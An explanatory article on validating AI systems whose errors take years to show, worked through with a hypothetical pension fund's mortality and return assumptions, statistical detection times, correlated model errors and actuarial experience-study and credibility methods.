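# Validating AI systems whose errors only become visible over very long horizons

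## Which AI errors take years to show, and why?

Validating an AI system means gathering evidence that its decisions are good enough for their intended use. For many systems the evidence comes quickly. A programmer can run code a model has written and see within seconds whether it works, and a radiologist can compare a model's reading of a scan with a biopsy result a week later. Other decisions can't be checked for years. If a system recommends how much a pension fund should put aside for people who will draw benefits into the 2070s, the fund has to act on the recommendation before most of the outcomes that would show whether it was right. The time between a decision and the outcome that would confirm or refute it is the feedback delay. When the delay is long, a system can repeat the same mistake many times before anyone has grounds to correct it, and the harm compounds.

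Researchers rarely watch AI systems long enough to see errors that take years to appear. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 papers that introduced systems using large language models, all from conferences on language processing and human-computer interaction between 2022 and 2024. It sorts evaluations into immediate (milliseconds or seconds), short-term (minutes or hours) and long-term (days or more). Only two of the 39 papers report deploying the system in the real world and studying how people used it, one for three days and one for over six months. Even six months is far too short to show whether a pension assumption is wrong. Most of the systems were research prototypes, and companies may well monitor live products for longer.

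### Long tasks and slow feedback

Feedback delay is different from task length, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because one of the best-known measures of AI progress is itself a length of time. The nonprofit evaluator METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts its chance of success at one half. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes them much sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations of public models and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming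 harder to measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in its standard suite as self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check automatically. These tests are designed to give feedback almost immediately, so they don't measure how long consequences take to appear.

Task length and feedback delay vary independently. A mathematician may spend a year on a proof that a program can check in minutes. A loan officer can spend an afternoon approving a mortgage that takes 30 years to repay. An actuary might spend a few weeks choosing a mortality assumption for a pension fund, and the consequences last half a century. A model with a time horizon of a month might do the actuary's work fluently, but its time horizon would not be evidence that the assumption was right.

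High reliability is very hard to measure when feedback is slow, because the measurement requires many scored cases. A researcher who co-wrote the original time horizon study warns in an article for METR (2026) that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than an AI system's time horizon. Some tasks, where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with scoring errors in far fewer than 1% of them. A fund that reviews its mortality assumption every four years would need 1,200 years to supply 300 scored cases. Pooling cases from many funds helps less than the number of funds suggests, because the same financial markets and medical advances affect them all, so they tend to be wrong at the same time.

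Slow feedback also makes models harder to train. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and math but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The research group Epoch AI found AI progress speeding up on three metrics, all weighted toward programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

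This is only suggestive, because an answer that is hard to score can still come quickly. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Scoring the designs took expert judgment, but it didn't take twenty years. It is much harder to find out how well models do on questions whose answers take decades to arrive, because people would probably stop using a model about a year into a twenty-year test.

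### Where AI works with slow feedback today

The pensions industry uses AI widely. *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own* (Tapper, 2026) relays figures from an October announcement by the UK regulator. Among financial services firms that answered one survey, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024. In a survey of 61 UK defined-benefit schemes by the consultancy Aon, 76% reported some use by trustees. Actuarial Post's *AI usage is now universal across the pensions industry* reports that every respondent to a survey of Society of Pension Professionals members uses AI, up from 87% a year before. People who answer a survey about AI probably use it more than people who ignore one, so the true shares may be lower.

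These figures count any use of AI, however minor. *Working with AI* (Blows, 2026), a January feature in a trade magazine, found that most pensions firms have AI but put it to few uses, including handling communications, taking minutes and summarizing documents. An error in the minutes comes to light at the next meeting. Errors that take years to show would be in investment, where the discussion is mostly about AI's potential. The Pensions Regulator writes that AI could radically improve how schemes invest and administer pensions, and *Better Together* (2026), an article in *The Actuary Magazine*, argues that it can strengthen investment decisions. Neither is evidence that AI systems now set funds' assumptions about deaths or returns.

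Lending errors have a shorter delay, but they can still take years to appear. A borrower can pay on time for three years and default in the fourth, and by then the model that scored the application will have scored many more. The 86% figure covers financial services as a whole, and Tapper gives no breakdown for lenders. Most large recommender systems, which pick the videos, articles or products a person sees next, are machine-learning systems. Clicks provide one kind of feedback almost immediately, but it takes a year or more to learn whether a year of recommendations left a person better informed or still willing to pay for the service.

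### Why a pension fund needs assumptions

In a defined-benefit pension, an employer promises each worker a set income from retirement until death, usually based on salary and years of service. The employer and often the workers pay into a fund, which invests the money to cover payments that fall due over decades. To set the yearly contribution, an actuary projects how many members will be alive in each future year and what the fund will owe them, then calculates the sum that, invested today, would cover those payments.

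The projection needs many assumptions, including pay, inflation and retirement ages, but death rates and investment returns matter most here. If the assumed death rates are too high, retirees live longer than the fund planned for, and it has to keep paying them. Adult death rates rise by roughly 10% with each year of age, so setting them 10% too high is like treating every retiree as about a year older than they are.

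The return assumption is the yearly investment return a fund expects over the long term. US public plans also use it to discount future benefits, which means converting a payment due later into the sum needed now. A fund that expects 7% a year will set aside $2,584 for a $10,000 payment due in 20 years. If its investments earn only 6%, it should have set aside $3,118. The gap is $534 on the first day, $956 after ten years and $1,712 when the payment is due. By then, some of the people who should have contributed the missing $534 have retired or moved on, and others have to make up the $1,712.

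A hypothetical pension fund, which later sections return to, has 20,000 retirees, about 500 of whom die each year. In a few minutes, an AI system reads the fund's records, published mortality tables and market data, and recommends a set of death rates, the rate at which they will fall, and an assumed investment return. The trustees adopt the recommendation and use it to set contributions.

### How an error stays hidden

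Some errors take years to show because the system predicts outcomes that are far off. Suppose a pension fund uses an AI system to forecast death rates. A member who retires this year at 62 will turn 90 in 2054. The fund can check the system's death rate for 90-year-olds this year, because it already has members of that age. But it can't yet check the forecast for 90-year-olds in 2054, which it needs to estimate how long today's new retirees will draw their pensions.

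Noise can hide an error even when outcomes arrive on time. Deaths happen partly by chance, and when they are independent of one another, a yearly count typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. For 500 expected deaths that is about 22, so a count of 480 or 520 is ordinary. (A bad flu winter adds more variation because it affects many members at once.) If the system's predicted death rates are 2% too high, it predicts 510 deaths when the true expectation is 500, a difference too small to detect in one year's count. Investment returns are far noisier. A fund might gain 15% one year and lose 5% the next, and neither result would reveal a one-point error in the predicted long-run average.

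Errors can also stay hidden because nobody sees what would have happened under a different decision. A lender that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the loans it made, so they may look excellent even if its model wrongly rejects a whole class of reliable borrowers. A pension fund's mortality assumption is easier to check. Retirees die at the same rate whatever the fund assumed, so the deaths eventually expose a bad assumption. They do not show whether the trustees would have done better with a different contribution rate or mix of investments, because the fund never tried those alternatives.

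Finally, a decision can change the outcomes people later use to judge it, so that feedback arrives but is misleading. A recommender system that predicts a person will like cooking videos shows more of them, the person watches some, and the viewing records then seem to confirm the prediction. If a model rates a town as risky, lenders may withdraw credit, causing local businesses to close and the remaining borrowers to default more often. A correct warning can also look wrong. If a predicted funding shortfall leads trustees to raise contributions, the shortfall never comes and the warning looks like a false alarm. In the pension example, trustees who adopt a high return assumption may buy riskier investments to reach it. The fund's return then depends partly on the assumption, and a few good years can seem to prove the system right when the fund has only taken more risk.

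Waiting helps when an outcome is years away, and a larger fund or a longer record reduces noise. But neither waiting nor more data shows whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, or what a viewer would have watched under a different system. To learn that, an organization has to set up a comparison before it makes the decisions. Without one, it may still be unable to tell after ten years of keeping records.

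### Level errors and trend errors

How long an error stays hidden also depends on whether it grows over time. A level error is an assumption that is wrong by a fixed proportion from the start, such as death rates set 10% too high. A trend error is an assumption that starts out correct but changes at the wrong rate, so the gap widens each year. In pensions, trend errors usually come from mortality improvement, the yearly percentage by which an actuary assumes death rates will fall.

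Suppose the system in the example gets today's death rates exactly right but assumes they will fall by 1% a year when they actually fall by 2%. After *n* years, its assumed rates are too high by a factor of (0.99 / 0.98)ⁿ. The table compares this trend error with a pure level error, and with a mixture in which the assumed rates start 5% too low and have the same wrong trend.

| Years since the decision | Level error only | Trend error only | Rates 5% too low at the start, plus the trend error |
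| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% too high | correct | 5% too low |
| 1 | 10% too high | 1% too high | 4% too low |
| 5 | 10% too high | 5% too high | correct, to within 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% too high | 11% too high | 5% too high |
| 20 | 10% too high | 23% too high | 16% too high |

The level error is already at its largest in the first year's data. The trend error is only about five deaths in the first year, well within the noise, but by the tenth year it is larger than the level error. The mixed case is the worst, because an actuary who compared predicted with actual deaths in the fifth year would find almost perfect agreement and have every reason to keep an assumption that was about to go wrong in the expensive direction.

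## How long does it take for data to expose a wrong assumption?

How long it takes for data to expose a wrong assumption depends on the size of the error compared with the noise in the outcomes. For some pension assumptions it takes about a year, and for others several centuries. The delay matters because the longer a fund relies on a wrong assumption, the more the error costs. A dollar invested at 7% a year grows to $7.61 in 30 years, while at 6% it grows to $5.74, about a quarter less. The gap is only 18 cents after ten years and 66 cents after twenty.

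### Testing one fund's assumptions

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that deaths in the hypothetical fund are independent of one another and stay near 500 a year. Suppose also that annual investment returns are independent from year to year and vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The fund compares outcomes with an assumption once, on a date chosen in advance, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. (A standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.) With this threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 5% if the assumption is correct.

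Level errors are the easiest to catch. If the assumption is right, the A/E ratio, which is actual deaths divided by predicted deaths, should be close to 1.00, with a standard error of about 1/√deaths. Pogrebivsky (2017) derives this formula in *Credibility Educational Resource for Pension Actuaries*, a guide for the Society of Actuaries, from the fact that a count of independent deaths varies by about its square root. For 500 deaths, the standard error is 0.045. If the assumed death rates are about 10% too high, the true ratio is about 0.90. This 0.10 gap equals 1.96 standard errors once the fund has recorded (1.96 / 0.10)² ≈ 384 deaths, which takes about nine months.

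But after nine months the fund has only an even chance of detecting the error. The measured ratio scatters around 0.90, which is also the alarm threshold at that point, so half the time the measured gap is too small to trigger the alarm. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real error, and researchers often aim for 80%. To reach that, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, to allow for random variation. The fund then needs (2.80 / 0.10)² = 784 deaths, or about 1.6 years of data.

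The wait is longer if a fund weights each death by the size of the pension, as it might to see the effect on its finances, because a few members with large pensions can dominate the result. In one of Pogrebivsky's worked examples, a plan needs 2,352 deaths to reach the precision that 1,537 would give if every death counted equally. A similar spread of pensions in the hypothetical fund would lengthen the wait from 1.6 years to about 2.4.

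### Waiting for a trend to show

In the trend error from the previous section, death rates fall by 2% a year instead of the assumed 1%, so the A/E ratio starts at 1.00 and drops by about 0.01 a year. The fund can detect this by fitting a straight line through its yearly ratios and testing whether the slope differs from zero. With T years of data, the standard error of the slope is about 0.045 × √(12 / (T³ − T)). After five years that is 0.014, which is larger than the slope itself. After ten years it is 0.005, and the fund has roughly even odds of detecting the error. The fund needs 13 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting it, and by then the assumed death rates are 14% too high.

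An actuary who was certain that the rates were right at the start could test directly for drift from 1.00, and would need only six years for even odds of detecting it and eight years for an 80% chance. Actuaries rarely have that certainty. In the mixed case, where the assumed rates also start 5% too low, the A/E ratio averages 0.996 over the first ten years, so only its slope shows the error.

A larger fund speeds up the detection of level errors more than trend errors. With ten times as many members, the fund would detect the level error ten times as fast. It would still need about six years to detect the trend error with 80% power, roughly half the original wait, because that error takes time to grow regardless of the fund's size.

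Real deaths also vary more than this calculation assumes. *Modelling and Management of Mortality Risk* notes that national death rates in most developed countries vary markedly from one year to the next. Individual luck should almost cancel out across a whole country, so much of this variation must come from causes that affect many people together, such as flu and heat. If such causes move the fund's A/E ratio up or down by 3 points in a typical year, detecting the trend error with 80% power takes about 14 years instead of 13. The effect is bigger for large funds. Even a fund with unlimited members would need about ten years, because a bad winter affects all of them.

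Bad years can also come in runs. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how much longer such runs make it take to detect a trend in environmental records, such as measurements of ozone. If one reading's noise has a correlation of φ with the next, the time needed grows by a factor of about ((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))^(1/3). In one of their examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive months raises the wait from 16.3 years to 23.4, because a run of high readings looks much like a trend. A sudden jump in the data, from a volcanic eruption or a new instrument, can add another 50% or more. A pandemic in the middle of a pension fund's record might do the same.

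Death rates in England and Wales show how slow this can be. Improvement slowed in the early 2010s, and people argued about whether the slowdown was a lasting change or a "blip". The UK's Office for National Statistics fitted lines with breakpoints to death rates from 1990 to 2017 to test whether the trend had changed. In June 2018 it reported a statistically significant slowdown, which was still evident after it added the 2018 deaths. Settling the question took more than five years, even with the records of an entire country, which has about a thousand times as many deaths a year as the hypothetical fund.

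### Why return assumptions take centuries to test

Suppose the system recommends a return assumption of 7% and the true long-run average is 6%. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of an average over T years is 12 / √T points. For a one-point error to reach 1.96 standard errors, the fund needs (1.96 × 12 / 1)² ≈ 553 years of returns. To detect the error with 80% power, it needs about 1,130 years.

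| Error in the assumption | Noise in one year's figure | Time for even odds of detection | Time for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death rates about 10% too high | 4.5% | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Death rates assumed to fall 1% a year, but fall 2% | 4.5% | 10 years | 13 years |
| Return assumption one point too high | 12 points | 553 years | 1,130 years |

These figures depend on the simple assumptions above, that deaths are independent and markets are steady. Larger errors in assumed returns show up sooner, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the error. Detecting a three-point error would still take longer than a typical career, with 61 years of data needed for a 50% chance of detection and about 126 years for an 80% chance.

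It can be more useful to fix the time and ask how large an error the fund could detect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on editing large files of R code, reports the smallest true effect that its design would detect with 80% power. For the pension fund after 30 years, the corresponding figure is about 6 percentage points. If the system had recommended 7% and the true average were 2%, 30 years of returns would more likely than not expose the mistake, but the fund would have a substantial chance of missing it.

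More frequent data do not shorten the wait. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proves that the precision of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the record, because total growth over a period depends only on the starting and ending values. Daily prices show the path between the two but add nothing to the estimate of the average. But they do improve estimates of volatility. According to Merton, an estimate of the variance over the same period is about nineteen times as precise with daily data as with yearly data. An AI system that read every trade of the past century could therefore estimate the market's volatility very precisely but its average return only roughly.

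Even 52 years of data give only a rough estimate of the stock market's average return. In Merton's data, US stock market returns from July 1926 to June 1978 had a standard deviation of about 20.4% a year. That gives the average annual return a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% range of 5.5 points in either direction. This calculation assumes that the true average stayed constant. If it changes over time, as Merton thinks likely, it is even harder to estimate.

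A fund could remove much of the noise by comparing its returns with those of a market index. This would show whether its managers chose good investments, but not whether 7% was a reasonable figure for the market as a whole, which is what the system had to predict.

### How widely 30-year returns can spread

Even when a projection's assumptions are correct, actual returns can differ widely from its median. Aon's *Capital Market Assumptions* (2026), prepared for the Nebraska Investment Council, projects a median return of 7.2% a year over 30 years for the state's school employees' and judges' pension plans, with a standard deviation of 9.9% in any one year. The middle half of the projected 30-year outcomes runs from 6.0% to 8.4% a year, and 90% fall between 4.2% and 10.2%. Over ten years, the 90% range is wider, from 2.2% to 12.2%.

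Compounding turns a fairly narrow range of average returns into a wide range of outcomes over 30 years. A dollar becomes $3.44 at 4.2% a year, $8.05 at the median of 7.2%, and $18.43 at 10.2%. All of these are ordinary results if Aon's projections are exactly right. A plan that earned 6.2% for three decades, a point below the median, would still be in the middle half of the projections. Its trustees might be short of a great deal of money and still have no good reason to conclude that the forecast had been wrong.

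Aon's 30-year range is almost exactly what the square-root formula gives for a known average of 7.2% and a standard deviation of 9.9%, but nobody knows the true average. *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Pastor and Stambaugh, 2009) shows why this uncertainty matters more over long periods. An error in the estimated average repeats every year, so it doesn't cancel out the way good and bad years partly do. If an investor estimates the average from T years of data and then invests for k years, the variance per year rises from σ² to σ²(1 + k/T). With 206 years of data and a 50-year horizon, the increase is about 24%. If only the last 50 years were relevant, the variance for a 30-year horizon would rise by 60%, and Aon's 90% range would widen to roughly 3.4% to 11.0%.

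Stock returns may also tend to bounce back after bad years, which would narrow the range. Pastor and Stambaugh's full model includes this effect, but they find that uncertainty about current and future expected returns outweighs it. They estimate that the variance per year is at least 1.3 times as high over 50 years as over one. Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, find instead that stocks are less volatile in the long run. They add the condition that investors never expect stocks to return less than a safe investment, which rules out many of the worst possibilities.

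The disagreement matters for how much risk a fund should take, but the test would take too long either way. If returns bounced back strongly enough to halve the long-run variance, the time needed for even odds of exposing the wrong assumption would fall from 553 years to about 277.

### When more decisions add little information

An AI system may make thousands of decisions a day, but this volume exposes a wrong assumption sooner only if the outcomes are close to independent. If every pair among n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. The denominator is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in clusters, such as households on the same street.

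Each outcome depends partly on its own luck and partly on luck it shares with the others. Averaging removes only the first kind. When the correlation between outcomes, ρ, is 0.01, 100 outcomes are as informative as about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are as informative as 91, and 10,000 as 99. The limit is 1/ρ, so no number of outcomes can be more informative than 100 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.01 is easy to overlook, but it can make a large sample much less informative. Suppose a lender's model approves 10,000 one-year loans at the same time, and 5% default on average, but the rate moves up or down by about two points with the economy. This gives a correlation of about 0.01 between any two loans made in the same year. The lender might think it had measured the default rate to within 0.4 points, when the true margin is about 4 points. Making 1,000 loans a year for ten years would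 give a much more precise estimate, but the lender would have to wait ten years for it. If each year's economy were independent of the last, those 10,000 loans would provide as much information as about 910 independent loans, compared with 99 if they were all made in the same year.

Correlations in tests of AI systems are often much higher than 0.01. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that test prompts often come from a modest number of templates, so a model that fails on one prompt tends to fail on similar ones. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, a test set is only as informative as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. If all the answers in a cluster are right or wrong together, the cluster counts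 as a single observation.

Asking the same model again adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

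Models from different companies often make the same errors, so consulting another company's model may add little protection. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had since been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

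Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are. He defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can agree more often than chance predicts simply because some questions are easy and others are hard. This is a good reason not to attribute all the correlation to shared training data. But whatever the cause, two models that fail on the same hard question give misleading reassurance to someone who wants a second opinion.

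### One model in many institutions

Suppose 1,000 funds like the hypothetical one adopt the same AI system's assumptions, and the assumed death rates are 10% too high everywhere. Together the funds record about 500,000 deaths a year, so their pooled records would expose the error within weeks if the deaths are independent. Pooling works best in cases like this, where the funds share the error but not most of the noise.

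Pooling data from many funds does little to expose a wrong assumption about returns, because the funds own many of the same stocks and bonds. If the correlation between any two funds' yearly returns is 0.9, 1,000 funds provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent funds. The time needed for a 50% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point error falls from 553 years with one fund to about 498 with 1,000, and adding more funds hardly changes it.

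Forecasts of death rates also suffer from shared uncertainty. Insurers traditionally rely on selling many policies so that individual luck cancels out. *Killing the Law of Large Numbers* (Milevsky, Promislow and Young, 2006) shows that when death rates themselves are uncertain, the risk per policy falls toward a fixed amount above zero as the number of policies grows. *Financial Valuation of Mortality Risk via the Instantaneous Sharpe Ratio* (2007), by the same authors, gives the example of a cure for cancer at some point in the next thirty years. A cure would lengthen lives in every fund at about the same time, so if the system failed to allow for it, all 1,000 funds would be short of money together.

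Using the same model can still look like the best choice to each institution. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule may be the best option for each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. If the 1,000 funds had used different forecasts, those that allowed for longer lives would have set aside more money, and the others could have compared assumptions with them long before the money ran short.

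## How do actuaries test assumptions against experience?

Pension actuaries check their assumptions with an experience study, which compares what happened in a group with what the assumptions predicted. The arithmetic is mostly multiplication and division, but it is harder to decide whom to count, for how long, and how far to trust a small sample. Anyone checking an AI system's long-term predictions will have to make the same decisions.

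State law requires CalPERS, which runs pensions for California's public employees, to complete an experience study every four years. The latest, CalPERS (2025), uses records from 2000 to 2023. In *Review of 2025 CalPERS Experience Study and Review of Actuarial Assumptions*, Driscoll and Berberian (2025), actuaries at the consultancy Gallagher, judged the proposed assumptions reasonable but questioned several of the methods.

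### From records to ratios

An actuary first chooses the study period. A longer period includes more deaths but reflects current conditions less closely. CalPERS used July 2015 to June 2019 for deaths among retirees. For members who quit their jobs, it used 14 years, down from 19 in its previous study, to give more weight to recent behavior. LACERS, the Los Angeles city employees' plan, used the three years to June 2025, and Gallagher (2025) used 2020 through 2024 for North Carolina. In the hypothetical fund, four years would include about 2,000 deaths.

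Cleaning the data includes making sure that everyone means the same thing by each field. The Actuaries Institute's *Framework for setting life insurance best estimate assumptions* (2017), an Australian guide, notes that a "claim date" could be the date of the incident, the diagnosis, the notification, the decision or the payment. It suggests reconciling records with audited accounts and comparing them with earlier periods. Outside reviewers may not catch errors made at this stage. CalPERS gave Driscoll and Berberian totals instead of individual records, so they could reproduce its ratios but couldn't judge the data behind them.

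The actuary then computes exposure, the time during which each person could have had the event and the study would have recorded it. At CalPERS, exposure starts once the study has begun and the member is eligible, and it stops when either the study or the eligibility ends. A woman who retired on January 1, 2017 and was still alive at the end of June 2019 adds 2.5 years to the study of retirees' deaths. Her working years don't count because the study covers only deaths after retirement.

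CalPERS counts a member who dies as exposed until the end of that year of age, which makes the resulting death rate a yearly probability. If 100 people begin the year and two die halfway through, the chance of dying was 2 in 100. Ending exposure at each death would give 2 in 99.

The actuary multiplies exposure by the assumed death rate to get the expected deaths. If women aged 80 contribute 1,000 years of exposure and the assumed rate is 4%, the expected number is 40. If 36 of them die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths (A/E) is 0.90. The actuary repeats this for each combination of age, sex and pension size, then adds up the actual and expected deaths to get ratios for larger groups.

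The ratio of actual to expected events for a large group can be close to 1 even when the assumption is badly wrong for part of the group. From 2015 to 2018, 1,285 local police officers in CalPERS retired because of a work-related disability, against 1,262 expected, for a ratio of 1.02. CalPERS had applied the same rates to sheriffs, but 40 of them retired this way, against 110 expected, for a ratio of 0.36. Pooling the two groups would have given a ratio of 0.97.

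Total deaths can also be close to the expected number even when the assumed rates fit poorly at many individual ages. Deaths among CalPERS's healthy retirees were 99.2% of the expected number for women and 95.3% for men, based on the rates that Driscoll and Berberian label "current". But those rates fell inside the 90% confidence interval around the observed rate at fewer than half of the individual ages.

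### Counting people and counting dollars

An A/E ratio can count every death equally or weight each one by the size of the pension. The two versions can differ even when the data are perfect. Suppose the hypothetical fund pays some retirees $10,000 a year and others $50,000, and a four-year study produces the following results.

| Yearly pension | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Expected yearly pensions ended | Actual yearly pensions ended | A/E by count | A/E by amount |
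| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 1,500 | 1,560 | $15.0 million | $15.6 million | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| $50,000 | 500 | 440 | $25.0 million | $22.0 million | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All | 2,000 | 2,000 | $40.0 million | $37.6 million | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The number of deaths matches the assumption exactly, but the pensions that ended with those deaths total 6% less than the fund expected, because the retirees who lived longer than predicted had larger pensions. This pattern is plausible, since better-paid people tend to live longer. CalPERS has used death rates weighted by benefit amount for its healthy retirees since 2021.

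The weighted ratio is closer to what matters to the fund but noisier, so it is useful to calculate both. Driscoll and Berberian note that weighted and unweighted rates should be similar if an actuary has split the data into the right subgroups, and that a wide gap suggests the model is missing something. In the table, the two ratios agree within each row and differ only in the total, so the missing variable is pension size.

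### Smoothing the rates

Observed death rates jump around from one age to the next, and nobody believes that 83-year-olds are really safer than 82-year-olds. Actuaries therefore smooth them. For retirees' deaths, CalPERS used a Whittaker-Henderson formula, which in its standard form chooses the smoothed rates *v* that minimize

Σ w(v − u)² + h Σ (Δ³v)²

Here *u* is the observed rate at each age, *w* is the amount of data behind it, and Δ³v is the third difference between neighboring rates, a measure of how unevenly the curve bends. The first sum penalizes distance from the data and the second penalizes roughness. The constant *h*, which CalPERS set at 10,000,000, controls the trade-off between them.

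The choice of formula mattered little in this case. Driscoll and Berberian smoothed the same deaths by an unrelated method and calculated the cost of a lifetime pension under each set of rates at 4% interest. For men at the four ages they report, the costs differed by no more than 0.3%.

They were less comfortable with the retirement rates, which CalPERS may have fitted to noise in the data. In many of its tables, every proposed rate fell within the 90% confidence interval around the observed rate. Even the true rates would probably fall outside some of those intervals. If the ages are independent, the chance that the true rates would fall inside every interval in a table with 26 ages, from 50 to 75, is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%.

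It is also a mistake to judge new rates by the data used to set them. CalPERS's old disability rates predicted 26 cases among school police officers, and 17 occurred. The proposed rates give 17, for a ratio of actual to predicted cases of 1.00, but they were derived from the same data, so only future cases can test them.

### How much weight a small sample deserves

A fund with few deaths has to decide how much to rely on its own ratio. The weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to its own data is called credibility, and the rest goes to a standard table or the existing assumption. The Actuarial Standards Board, which sets standards for US actuaries, traces work on this problem in *Credibility Procedures* (2013) to a 1914 paper by Albert Mowbray on how much payroll an insurer had to cover before its own claims gave a dependable premium.

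The older method, limited fluctuation credibility, starts with a tolerance. Suppose an actuary wants to be 90% sure that chance has moved the A/E ratio by no more than 5%. With *n* deaths, the ratio's standard error is about 1/√n, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of its center. So 1.645/√n must be at most 0.05, and *n* must be at least (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082. CalPERS uses this number as its standard for full credibility. To be 95% sure, the actuary would need 1,537 deaths.

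With fewer deaths, the actuary multiplies the existing rates by a blend of the two sources:

adjusted factor = Z × (A/E) + (1 − Z) × 1.00

Only the first term contains random variation, and its standard error is Z/√n. Setting this equal to 1/√1,082, the standard error allowed at full credibility, gives Z = √(n/1,082). A fund with 400 deaths and an A/E ratio of 0.90 has a weight of Z = √(400/1,082) ≈ 0.61. Its adjusted factor is 0.61 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 1.00 ≈ 0.94, so it would lower its assumed death rates by 6% instead of 10%.

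Driscoll and Berberian calculated the weight for women in CalPERS who had retired because of a work-related disability. The group had 287 deaths against 316 expected, a ratio of 0.91, and the weight was 52%. The formula would lower the assumed rates by about 5%.

CalPERS instead applied the 1,082-death standard separately at each age, so even a large group's data could get little weight. Its male retirees with work-related disabilities had 2,553 deaths, more than twice the standard, but their data got at most about 30% of the weight at any single age. The new rates were therefore almost identical to the old ones. This did little harm because the overall ratio of actual to expected deaths was 1.02. It mattered more for women with disabilities unrelated to work, who had 2,469 deaths against 2,836 expected, a ratio of 0.87. CalPERS's proposed rates raised that ratio only to about 0.90. Driscoll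 and Berberian suggest that future studies consider using the overall ratio when data at single ages are thin. They doubt that adjusting all ages by one factor would suit these women, though, because the smoothed rates were above the existing assumption at some ages and below it at others.

Limited fluctuation credibility takes no account of how much groups really differ. If every fund in the country had nearly the same death rates, a ratio of 0.90 from 400 deaths would probably be luck. If funds varied widely, it would probably be real. Bühlmann credibility, the main alternative, builds this in. Suppose the true ratios of different funds vary around 1.00 with a standard deviation of τ. An estimate that gives weight *Z* to a fund's own data has an expected squared error of

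Z²/n + (1 − Z)²τ²

The first term is the noise in the fund's own ratio, and the second is the error from treating the fund as average. The total is smallest when Z = n/(n + k), with k = 1/τ². The value of k is 100 if funds typically differ by 10% and 400 if they differ by 5%.

| Deaths | Limited fluctuation | Bühlmann, funds differ by 5% | Bühlmann, funds differ by 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
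| 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1,082 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The Actuarial Standards Board describes both methods and leaves the choice to the actuary's judgment. Bühlmann credibility works better when records from many comparable groups are available, because the actuary can use them to estimate how much the groups differ. For a single fund with no comparable groups, *k* is a guess, and the limited fluctuation method is easier to explain and check.

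### Splitting each year's surprise

The next experience study can be four years away, so actuaries also carry out a gain and loss analysis, usually every year. They start with last year's liability, the present value of the benefits the fund owes, and use the old assumptions to add interest and newly earned benefits and subtract payments. This gives what the fund would owe if everything had gone as predicted. They then recalculate the liability from the new records and divide the difference among its causes, such as deaths, retirements and pay raises.

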